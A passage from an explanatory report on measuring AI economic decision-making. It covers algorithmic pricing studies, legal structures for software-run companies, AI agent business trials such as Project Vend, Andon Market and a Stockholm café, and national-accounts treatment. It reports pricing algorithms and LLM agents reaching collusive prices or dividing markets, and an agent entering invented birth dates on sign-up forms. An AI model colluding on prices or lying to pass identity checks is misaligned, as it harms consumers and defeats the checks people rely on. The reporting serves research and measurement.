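| 7 | $13.90 | $13.85 | $13.90 | $14.50 | $14.60 |
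| 8 | $13.40 | $13.35 | $13.40 | $14.50 | $14.70 |
| 9 | $13.70 | $13.65 | $13.40 | $14.50 | $14.00 |
| 10 | $14.20 | $14.15 | $14.20 | $14.50 | $14.90 |
| Price changes | | 9 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.91 | −0.38 | 0.12 |
| Flagged | | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The test correctly flags shop A, whose software undercuts the large rival by five cents. It wrongly flags shop B, whose owner looks up the rival's price each morning and copies it, though she forgot on days 5 and 9. It misses shop D, whose software forecasts demand and ignores rivals. Two shops use software and the test flags two, so the total is correct even though one of the flagged shops doesn't use software.

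Checking more often would help with shop B, because software can respond at three in the morning while the owner is asleep. But very frequent checks introduce errors. When Chen and colleagues checked five products every minute, 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one, probably because some of Amazon's servers were still showing old prices.

### Sudden breaks at German petrol stations

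Software like shop D's may still be detectable when a company first installs it, because the company's prices start to follow a different pattern. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for such breaks at German petrol stations, whose prices are public. They used four markers: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, the response to crude oil prices, and the response to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its clearest breaks in at least two markers came within four weeks of each other.

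*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the study's coauthors, reports that about 20% of stations met this test. Most breaks came in the summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available in Germany, judging by suppliers' marketing.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when it expects its business to change anyway. The study therefore used how widely each station's brand had adopted, since a head office that supports the software makes adoption more likely whatever the station's own prospects. It estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, with a much stronger effect at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all of them adopted, relative to markets where none did. On a margin of 10 cents a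 litre, a rise of that size would add about €2 to the price of a 50-litre tank.

Some sources cite an earlier figure from Assad's 2020 draft, which reported a 28% rise in two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing, and no change where only one did. The later figure also includes three-station markets, which may explain part of the difference.

The four markers are indirect evidence, because a new pricing policy at a brand's head office might shift two of them in the same month without any new software. The researchers also could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same software supplier. A shared supplier could coordinate its customers' prices, while separate programs would have to reach high prices independently.

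### Online shops and groceries

The highest estimate for an online marketplace is for Bol.com, the largest in the Netherlands and Belgium. Calzolari and Hanspach cite research suggesting that more than half of its sellers might use pricing algorithms. Competition authorities have also asked companies directly. The Norwegian Competition Authority (2021) surveyed mainly companies with online stores, in categories that people largely buy online. Sampling this way is sensible for finding pricing software, but the results would overstate its use in retail as a whole.

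None of these sources gives the share of retail sales made at prices set by software. Even for a single shop, the share could vary widely depending on whether it counts products or sales value. If a supermarket sells 30,000 products and lets software price the 3,000 most popular, software sets 10% of its prices, but those products account for perhaps half of its sales by value.

Some pricing software also can't be detected by checking prices from one account. In 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, a US campaign group, had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart, from the same stores at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it was running random price tests that did not use shoppers' personal data, and stopped them that December. The comparison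 did not measure how many of Instacart's prices a person had chosen.

### Rents

Rental housing has better data, partly because one company, RealPage, dominates the market for software that recommends rents. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to identify which property managers used such software. By the end of 2019, it covered about 25% of the apartment buildings in their data. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gives a similar figure for RealPage alone. The American Economic Liberties Project alleges a far higher figure in *A New Culprit in the Housing Crisis*.

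| Share | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | All US rental homes | Calder-Wang and Kim |
| Nearly 25% | Rentals in multifamily housing | White House |
| 30% | Rentals in buildings with 20 or more apartments | Calder-Wang and Kim |
| About 90% (alleged) | "Investment-grade" apartments | American Economic Liberties Project |

The first three figures are compatible, because large buildings use the software most. The last has a different numerator as well as a different denominator. It counts the apartments of RealPage's clients, who may buy the company's other products rather than its pricing software. All four figures also overstate how many rents software sets, because the landlord's staff can reject a recommendation.

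Calder-Wang and Kim also tested whether the software raises rents by helping landlords coordinate or just by helping them react faster. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software cut rents more than similar buildings and filled more apartments, as faster reactions would predict. But in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments, which faster reactions alone would not explain. Nearby use of a different company's software had no significant effect.

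They then built a model of renters' choices and found that the rents fitted better if users of the same software maximised their joint profit than if each landlord maximised its own. The difference came to $25 a month per apartment in 2019. They estimate the total for 4.2 million apartments at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for each comes to $1.26 billion.

One objection is that sharing information can change rents even if nobody is colluding. If RealPage's data show that demand is strong across a city, each landlord has its own reasons to charge more. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate the two effects in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, so both of the original authors evidently regard the question as open. The markup may be small because landlords in a busy market already compete less, and so have less to gain from coordinating.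 Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in PYMNTS that a nearly full building has few empty apartments for tenants who leave a more expensive rival.

### Airlines and hotels

In July 2025 Delta Air Lines reported using AI software from Fetcherr to help set fares on about 3% of its domestic network, and aimed to reach 20% by the end of the year. After US senators raised concerns, Delta told them it did not use personal data to set individual fares.

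The 3% understates how many of Delta's fares were set by software, because staff were not pricing the other 97% by hand. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that airlines were the first industry to set prices with revenue management software, and hotels followed. If Delta reached 20%, newer software mostly replaced older software, and the share of fares set by people could have stayed the same.

There is also no good denominator for calculating the share of hotel prices set by software. Lawsuits have named some users of pricing software, including casino-hotels, but the defendants are not a representative sample of hotels. A hotel chain could get a useful figure from its own records by counting the nights it sold at a price that software set and nobody changed. Airlines could do the same with tickets.

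### How prices can rise without an agreement

Calzolari and Hanspach write that simple algorithms can raise prices by reacting quickly to rivals, citing theoretical work in which the algorithms don't learn and the sellers don't conspire. Suppose a shop sells 100 sacks of oats a day at $14 each, and each sack costs it $10, for a daily profit of $400. If it cuts the price to $13.50 and sells 40 more sacks, its profit rises to $490. But if its rival's software, which need only be Level 1, matches the cut within minutes, the shop still sells 100 sacks and earns only $350. A shop that expects this will leave its price alone, and so will other shops whose rivals use such software.

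Programs that learn may reach the same result without anyone writing such a rule. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) simulated markets in which each company used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error.

1. It keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price, given what everyone charged last time.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest expected profit, but sometimes tries another at random.
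3. It sees what it earned and corrects the table.

The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. Their profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. For example, if the companies would earn $100 under competition and $200 as a monopoly, they would earn $170 to $190 using the programs.

High prices alone might mean that the programs had not learned to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This response makes undercutting unprofitable, and human cartels use it to deter their members from undercutting each other.

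Critics doubt that this would happen in a real market. In a typical case the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down. At the time of Chen and colleagues' study, Amazon let sellers change a price only every 20 minutes, so that many rounds would have taken about 32 years. The simulated markets also had few companies and mostly stable conditions, and a program loses money while it is still experimenting. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes another criticism, that competitors could exploit such programs.

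Calzolari and Hanspach note that suppliers often train learning software in a virtual market before selling it. This removes much of the delay while the software learns, but a program that learned to cooperate with a copy of itself may not cooperate with different software.

Language models are a stronger answer because they come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers and quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high prices went. One cause was the models' reasoning about the risk of starting a price war. A shop owner could therefore unknowingly raise prices across a market by choosing one phrase over another. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models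 that chose how much of several goods to sell divided the markets between them.

These experiments answer the objection about learning time better than the one about realism, since the markets are still simulated. It is also unclear how many sellers let a language model set their prices. Sellers can try it, since *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint from Anthropic for building shopping and merchant agents. Of the studies here, those of German petrol and US rents are the most relevant to practice, but neither could examine the software.

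### What the law makes visible

New York law has the nearest thing to a public label for prices set by algorithms. Since November 2025, it has required businesses, with some exceptions, to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when they use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. Researchers could count these notices on a sample of online shops. The count would miss most of the software described above, because a tool that follows a rival's price or forecasts total demand doesn't need personal data.

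The notices may not last. In June 2026 the state legislature voted to largely ban surveillance pricing, but not digital price tags (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). As of 19 November, Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the bill (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). New York City's council approved its own ban in November (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). Shops that obey the bans will have no such pricing to disclose, and any that ignore them are unlikely to post a notice.

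California's law on shared pricing algorithms, in force since January 2026, covers software that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits both using such software in a conspiracy to restrain trade and coercing anyone to adopt the prices the software recommends. The law requires no label or register, but it makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive an early request for dismissal, after which a company may have to hand over records of how its software works. That could matter in cases like those against the casino-hotels. Federal courts dismissed two of these cases because the hotels' software did not pool rivals' private data, according to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026).

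RealPage settled with the US Justice Department in November 2025, agreeing to stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, to train its models on private data only if it is at least a year old, and to accept an outside monitor. The department's case against landlords continued, and Willow Bridge became the latest to settle (Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). Renters sued RealPage separately, and a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that case in October 2026 (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled with the renters denied wrongdoing.

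The renters' case may be the most useful for measurement. It covers people who rented at a property with a licence for RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, includes a list of properties. Researchers could match the addresses to rent records and test whether methods like those used on Amazon and in Germany correctly identify the buildings on the list. A licence shows only that a landlord had the software, so researchers would still need RealPage's own records to learn how often staff changed the rent it recommended.

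## Finding companies and accounts operated by AI agents

Pricing software makes one kind of decision for a company that people run. An AI agent that ran the whole company would also have to hold money, make contracts and deal with the authorities, all of which leave records. But most of those records name a person or another company, because the authorities ask who owns and represents a business and rarely ask who makes its decisions.

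### What an AI system needs to run a business

If the granola couple retire and leave the business to an AI agent, the agent will need a legal entity that can own the ovens, somewhere to keep money, a way to make contracts, and a person to sign whatever software can't.

Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires every director of a corporation to be human, and Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. By contrast, another company can usually manage a US limited liability company (LLC), and the LLC's founders generally don't have to tell the state who or what will make the decisions.

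When a company opens an account, a US bank generally has to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. Even a company with no owners would therefore have to name somebody. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require a name, and software can create a private key and start receiving money within seconds, but the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars usually check identity.

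Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The contract binds the person or company using the software. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's support chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after paying full price. The airline denied responsibility. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and made the airline pay.

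### Legal routes to a company run by software

The best-known proposal is a company with no members, which the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described in 2014. An LLC's members are its owners.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rulebook, which commits the LLC to act on the decisions of a particular piece of software.
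3. The person leaves, and the LLC carries on without members.

The dispute is mainly about the third step. Under a model law that many states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, argued in 2018 that legislators never meant to allow such companies and that courts would be unlikely to accept Bayern's reading. Two LLCs could own each other so that each had a member, but a court that rejected an LLC without members might well reject this arrangement too.

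Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that an algorithm wouldn't need an ownerless company, because it could control an ordinary one through people who follow its instructions. The company's public filings would look normal. He expects such entities to do best in crime and terrorism at first, partly because nobody can imprison an algorithm. He also doubts that governments could stop them, because states and countries compete to register companies.

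LoPucki's version would need a nominee director, a person who lends their name and follows instructions. This makes the software's control fragile, because the nominee has the legal power to ignore the instructions or empty the account, and is the person a court can punish if the company breaks the law.

A trust has a similar weakness. A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit or, in some states, for a purpose with no beneficiary. The trust's terms could require a human trustee to follow an AI system's advice, but the trustee would still hold the title and owe the legal duties. In a 1992 article, Lawrence Solum considered making the AI system itself the trustee. One objection was that the system could not compensate anyone it harmed, and he replied that insurance might cover the damage.

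Wyoming has gone furthest in recognising management by software. Its 2021 law on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that run their affairs partly through programs on a blockchain, allows an LLC to be "algorithmically managed". But it requires the programs to be updatable, so somebody normally keeps the power to change them. A second Wyoming law, in force since 2024, covers non-profit associations with at least 100 members. Neither law was written with language models in mind. A DAO whose program only pays out after a vote is at level 1 of the delegation scale.

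Other scholars object to giving AI systems legal rights at all. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued in 2017 that people could use systems with such rights to escape liability, much as they use shell companies. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. These laws do little to block the routes above, because the company or trustee is the legal person and the software only makes the decisions. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would do more, since it would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers. Legislators in other states have proposed similar bills, and some may have since become law. Even the Ohio bill would be hard to apply where a human director approves whatever the software proposes.

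### Businesses that AI agents have run

In each of the trials below, a person or an ordinary company owned the assets and let an AI agent use them, so none of the trials needed an ownerless company.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase of this experiment, Project Vend, the agent chose the stock and set the prices, while Andon Labs restocked the shelves and posed as the agent's wholesaler. Anthropic reports that the agent lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost. The agent also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

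The second phase used newer models and better tools, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks became rare. The agent still had no way to pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. The overseers also stepped in when the agent, confused by staff during a vote on a name for its AI chief executive, announced that a staff member had won the job.

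Such interventions make the financial results hard to interpret. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with combined sales of more than $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff, who processed refunds by hand and reviewed outgoing emails. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It later asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. Without that conversation, the shop would have owed more than three times the machines' combined sales.

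Andon Labs then moved on to larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. That month Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini.

The café shows how much the date of a report matters. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the café's first two weeks. By 12 May, it had sold $5,700 of goods but spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget (Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some of that spending was on setup. But by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI model cost at least as much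 as the café took in (Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

The most systematic trial began on 30 November 2026. Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each to invent and run, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a US bank account and a debit card. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. The results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to the same loss. Astra lost the least because it did the least, selling nothing and spending little. Three days is too short to judge a business, especially one that has to find its first customers.

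The trial provides better evidence about the need for a human name. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to give a false one. Astra declined to agree to websites' terms for its businesses, and it asked for a person's help 21 times. A bank account was not enough, because ordinary websites also expect a person with a date of birth and the authority to agree to terms. Agents can get past some of these checks by lying, which makes sign-up data less reliable for finding them.

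Other companies have run similar experiments. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to expand an existing phone app. It gained five users but no new revenue, and its balance fell from $350.00 to $250.50. The headline loss of $447 must therefore include more than the money it spent. Skyfall AI has bought three businesses for its Steve-001 system to run. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that one business's monthly revenue had risen 127.7%, while another's was 3% lower than when Skyfall bought it. These are the best results of any trial here, but they measure revenue, not profit.

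The best-known cryptocurrency case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey set up to post on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. A stranger then created a token called GOAT based on the bot's jokes, and the bot promoted it. The token's total market value passed $1 billion. People had sent tokens to the bot's wallet, which became worth millions of dollars on paper. Ayrey controlled the wallet and screened the posts, though some headlines called the bot the first AI millionaire. Most of the wealth came from gifts and a speculative boom, so the balance is weak evidence of how well the bot managed money.

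| Case | Money involved | Who owned the assets | Known human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase two | Small office shops | The companies running the trial | A person checked every purchase |
| Andon Market | $100,000 budget | Andon Labs | Staff approve significant purchases |
| Stockholm café | $21,000 budget | Andon Labs | Andon Labs signed the lease; frequency of later involvement unknown |
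| 15 test businesses | $15,000 | Andon Labs | At least 21 requests for help |
| Phone app | $350 | Bottleneck Labs | The company ended the trial after 24 hours |
| Truth Terminal | $50,000 gift, plus tokens | Ayrey, for the bot | Ayrey screened its posts |

The owner could step in in every case, but none of the accounts of these cases gives the number of agent decisions a person examined or the number that person changed, and both are needed to judge control. All six cases are at level 3 or below. Project Vend's purchases were at a lower level because each needed approval.

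### Who fired the shop assistant

Public descriptions often overstate an agent's independence. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the company's agents run businesses with no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), but Moneywise reports that staff still approve significant purchases at its shop, Andon Market. The shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and lists its AI agent, Luna, as "Owner", although Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the workers. A web search for AI-owned businesses would find this shop, and a researcher who relied on its website would misclassify it.

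In August 2026, several news outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs asked Luna to review the attendance records. Luna suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Human staff reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

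People therefore raised the question, steered the answer and made it final. A fair record would list the dismissal as a joint decision that people mostly controlled. Luna probably has more authority over matters nobody reports on, such as which candles to stock.

### Why registers of agents mislead

Finding AI agents through public registers is harder than it looks. The largest is ERC-8004, the blockchain register described earlier, where anyone with a wallet can make an entry and link it to a file describing an agent. By the end of October 2026, ASPERN had read 1,684,273 registrations, and only 206,180 (12%) had a readable description.

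*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, published in June, collected every registration and review in the register on three blockchains, from launch until 13 May. It then downloaded the linked files and checked whether each followed the required format and listed at least one service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
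| Valid description | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid description with at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appeared to be fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

About 12,000 of the 173,000 entries, or 7%, passed the test in the fourth row. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the entries, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half of them. Reviews do not help pick out the real agents. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents, and once the researchers removed suspicious reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no reviews left.

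Growth figures are no more reliable. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 entries across 26 networks on 3 August, less than a quarter of ASPERN's total 12 weeks later. Using the two totals to measure growth could be misleading, because the studies may have counted differently. Jin and colleagues evidently counted differently from the June study, since they found 40,591 entries on Base, about 10,000 fewer than that study had already found there in May.

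Jin and colleagues also checked whether registered agents are active. They sampled 746 entries that advertised a tool for AI models to use, traced them to 605 wallets, and found that 445 of the wallets (74%) had sent at least one transaction in 2026. This is a much better result than for the register as a whole, but it covers only entries that advertised a tool. When an entry named no separate wallet for the agent, the researchers used the owner's wallet, so some of the activity may have been a person's.

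The register also omits some agents. Luna, for example, needs a bank account and a candle supplier, and neither requires a blockchain entry.

### How to search for AI-run companies

No single source would identify these companies, so a search has to combine several.

1. Start with the suppliers. Ask the platforms, banks and card companies that offer accounts to AI agents how many businesses they serve. Andon Labs opened its own platform to others in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This would miss anyone who gives an agent the password to an ordinary account.
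2. Search company registers for DAOs, and for groups of companies with the same address, formation date and director. Such groups may also be the work of an agency that forms companies for thousands of ordinary clients. The operating agreement, which would reveal a company's reliance on software, is usually private.
3. Look up legal entity identifiers, 20-character codes that financial firms use to tell companies apart. The records often name a company's parent, which helps trace a subsidiary to an AI developer. But most small companies have no code, because they don't trade securities.
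4. Check beneficial-ownership data to find out which people own or control the company.
5. For blockchain accounts, find out how many keys must sign a payment, who can replace them, and whether signatures arrive at all hours. A wallet that needs two signatures may have a human reviewer, or one program may hold both keys.
6. Inspect a sample of the companies found. Ask for logs of what the agent proposed, what people changed and who can cut off its access.

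Beneficial-ownership data became much less useful in the United States in 2025. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, who owned or controlled them. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the requirement only for foreign companies registered to do business in the country. The exemption covered nearly all of the roughly 32 million companies FinCEN had expected to report.

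FinCEN had never planned to publish the ownership data, so the public lost little directly, but investigators lost a way to discover that one person controlled, say, 200 LLCs. Someone running many AI businesses might produce that pattern. Banks still have to identify the owners of many companies that open accounts, but each bank keeps its own private records. Britain's register of people with significant control is public, so it would be a better place to start.

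Even a complete register of beneficial owners would not identify an AI economic principal, because a beneficial owner is by definition human. If the granola couple kept their shares and never looked at the business again, the register would correctly list them as owners. Researchers could still use the register to find someone to ask about the business.

Researchers could estimate how many companies they have missed by comparing two lists. Suppose suppliers identify 60 AI-run companies, a separate search of registers and wallets finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The search found 12 of the suppliers' 60, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all AI-run companies, there are 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 in total, of which 112 are on neither list. This works only if being on one list makes a company no more likely to be on the other. Companies that seek publicity will probably appear on both, which would make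 the estimate too low. A company whose operator is hiding it may have almost no chance of appearing on either.

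## Where AI economic principals would appear in official statistics

An AI-run company that avoids every register may still appear in its country's economic statistics, because its customers and suppliers report what they buy and sell. National accounts, the framework for calculating gross domestic product (GDP), are meant to cover all such activity. They would probably include some of the company's earnings but would not show that software made its decisions.

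### Who counts as a unit

Countries compile their accounts under an international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA), which the UN Statistical Commission revised in 2025. The standard divides the economy into institutional units. A draft chapter of the new version, the UN Statistics Division's *Institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, defines a unit as an entity "capable, in its own right, of owning assets, incurring liabilities" and doing business with others. Such a unit:

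- has the right to own goods and assets;
- takes economic decisions for which the law holds it responsible;
- can usually take on debts and enter into contracts;
- has a complete set of accounts, or could sensibly have one.

Households and legal or social entities, such as companies, charities and government bodies, can qualify as units. Each unit belongs to one of five sectors: non-financial corporations, financial corporations, general government, households, and non-profit institutions serving households. The granola couple are one unit, because people who share a home and pool their income rarely have separable accounts. If their business is unincorporated, it belongs to the same unit.

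An AI agent can meet two parts of this test. It makes economic decisions, and if it uses a blockchain wallet, the ledger lists every payment in and out, so a statistician could compile its accounts more easily than many families'. It fails the test because it cannot legally own anything or be held responsible for its decisions. When Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot for misinforming a customer, a tribunal held the airline responsible. If a country gave AI systems legal personhood, thousands of new units could appear in its national accounts even if the same people and systems were making the decisions as before.

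### What the 2025 revision changes

An AI system is not a unit, so accountants treat it as something a unit owns. Another draft chapter, the UN Statistics Division's *Digitalisation*, classes AI as a special type of software. It encourages countries to report AI as an "of which" item within software. For example, a country might report $100 billion of software, of which $15 billion is AI.

That line would be a poor measure of control. Strassner explains in *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* that accountants value purchased software at its market price and software a company makes for itself at cost. If a company spends $5 million building an agent and then lets it manage $500 million, the AI line rises by $5 million. The accounts also record no investment when an AI system improves through use, although accountants may assume that it will last longer. An agent could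 therefore move from level 2 to level 4 of the delegation scale without any change in its recorded value.

The UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* describes a 2024 consultation in which some statisticians also questioned the line's usefulness. They asked how a figure for AI assets would help anyone study the labour market, one of its stated purposes. The drafters agreed to reword the passage.

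Data that a business uses in production for more than a year now count as an asset too, usually valued at the cost of producing them. Crypto assets fall into two main groups. A token that represents a debt or a share in a company is a financial asset. Bitcoin counts as a non-produced non-financial asset because nobody owes its holder anything, according to Dinero's *IMF introduces new economic standards to better measure digital assets*. It is therefore part of national wealth but not of GDP. If an agent swaps its dollar stablecoins for bitcoin, its savings move to a different part of its owner's balance sheet.

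Most of this will take years to appear in published figures. The IMF (2025) encourages countries to adopt the new standard by 2029–2030, but minutes from the UN Statistics Division describe those dates as guidelines only.

### One agent in several sets of accounts

Suppose an agent sells households $2,000 of meal plans a year and pays $1,200 for computing and data. Its value added, which is its sales minus the inputs it uses up, is $800. It has no employees, so if we ignore taxes and the ageing of its software, all $800 is operating surplus, the part of value added left after wages.

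This sum depends on the contracts. If $300 of the $1,200 buys a dataset that the agent can use freely for several years, accountants treat the $300 as investment rather than a running cost. Value added then rises to $1,100, although the agent has the same amount of cash left.

**A household owns it.** If the granola couple own the agent personally, its business is part of their household, and the $800 goes in the households sector. National accountants normally call the surplus of a household business "mixed income" because it includes a reward for the owners' own work. The label would fit badly here, since the couple might not have done any of the work.

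An exception applies to quasi-corporations, which are unincorporated businesses that have complete accounts and operate as if they were separate companies. The aim is to record businesses separately from their owners when they are "sufficiently self-contained and independent". An agent that pays its own bills and sends the couple some money each year could plausibly qualify. Its $800 would then move to the non-financial corporations sector, and any money the couple withdrew would be treated like a dividend. This is the closest the accounts come to recognising an independent agent, but a shop run by a hired manager could qualify in the same way. Countries have also found the category hard to apply to household businesses.

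If a company owns the AI system, the $800 is included in the company's operating surplus and not shown separately. A food manufacturer with a surplus of $3 million from everything else would have a surplus of $3,000,800.

Suppose the engineer who set up the agent has vanished, and statisticians cannot tell who owns the wallet or where the owner lives. The SNA assigns a company without premises to the country where it is incorporated, but a wallet isn't incorporated anywhere. Statisticians could assume that an unknown domestic household runs the business and include the $800 in an estimate of hidden activity.

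They could also assume that the seller is foreign. The customers' $2,000 then counts as imports. If the computing and data come from a domestic supplier, its $1,200 counts as exports. The contribution to GDP is

$2,000 of household spending + $1,200 of exports − $2,000 of imports = $1,200.

It would have been $2,000 with a domestic owner. The missing $800 would not appear in any other country's GDP either, unless its statisticians knew about the agent.

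| Owner | Where the $800 goes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The couple | Households | Mixed income |
| The couple, with the business run separately | Non-financial corporations | Operating surplus |
| A food manufacturer | Non-financial corporations | Operating surplus |
| Unknown, assumed domestic | Households, as an estimate | Mixed income |
| Unknown, assumed foreign | Outside the country's GDP | None |

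None of these entries records who chose the recipes, the prices or the supplier. The entries would be the same if the couple had written every meal plan themselves.

### Companies on autopilot

Statisticians already deal with companies that have hardly any decisions to make. A special-purpose entity (SPE) is a registered company with few or no employees, little physical presence and a foreign parent. The parent usually wants easier borrowing, lower taxes or more secrecy. The Australian Bureau of Statistics staff paper *Special Purpose Entities* (2004) describes such companies as "on auto-pilot". An SPE's founders agree on its functions in advance, and it needs so little direction afterwards that "control may not be visible".

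The draft SNA assigns a company that passively holds assets as follows.

1. If it has some real control over its assets and bears their risks and rewards, it is a unit of its own, normally in the financial corporations sector.
2. If it cannot act independently and is in the same country as its parent, accountants merge it into the parent.
3. If its parent is in another country, it is a separate unit even when it cannot act independently.

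The third rule gives each country a record of what is registered there. It also means that whether a passive company counts as a unit depends on its parent's address.

Statisticians could easily misclassify an AI-run company. A head office manages its subsidiaries, while a holding company in the strict sense only owns them and belongs in the financial sector. When statisticians cannot tell the two apart, the draft recommends looking at employment, and treats zero employees as a clear sign that a company is not a head office. A company with no staff whose software sets budgets and prices for ten bakeries it owns would be doing a head office's work, but statisticians following the draft would classify it as a holding company.

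Trusts, where title and benefit are already separate, raise the problem more directly. The UN Statistics Division concedes that it is hard to establish who has "autonomy of decision" in a trust, so its draft classifies trusts by who bears the risks and rewards. A domestic trust with one beneficiary who takes all the gains and losses belongs to that beneficiary's sector. If several beneficiaries share them, the trust is a separate unit.

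Suppose the couple put their $180,000 in a trust and let an AI agent choose the investments. Statisticians would record the money under their adult daughter's household if she is the only beneficiary, but under a financial institution if she shares it with two cousins who live elsewhere. The agent makes the same decisions in both cases. Software has no gains or losses of its own, so risk and reward can never identify it as the decision-maker, though they are a sensible guide when the possible decision-makers are people.

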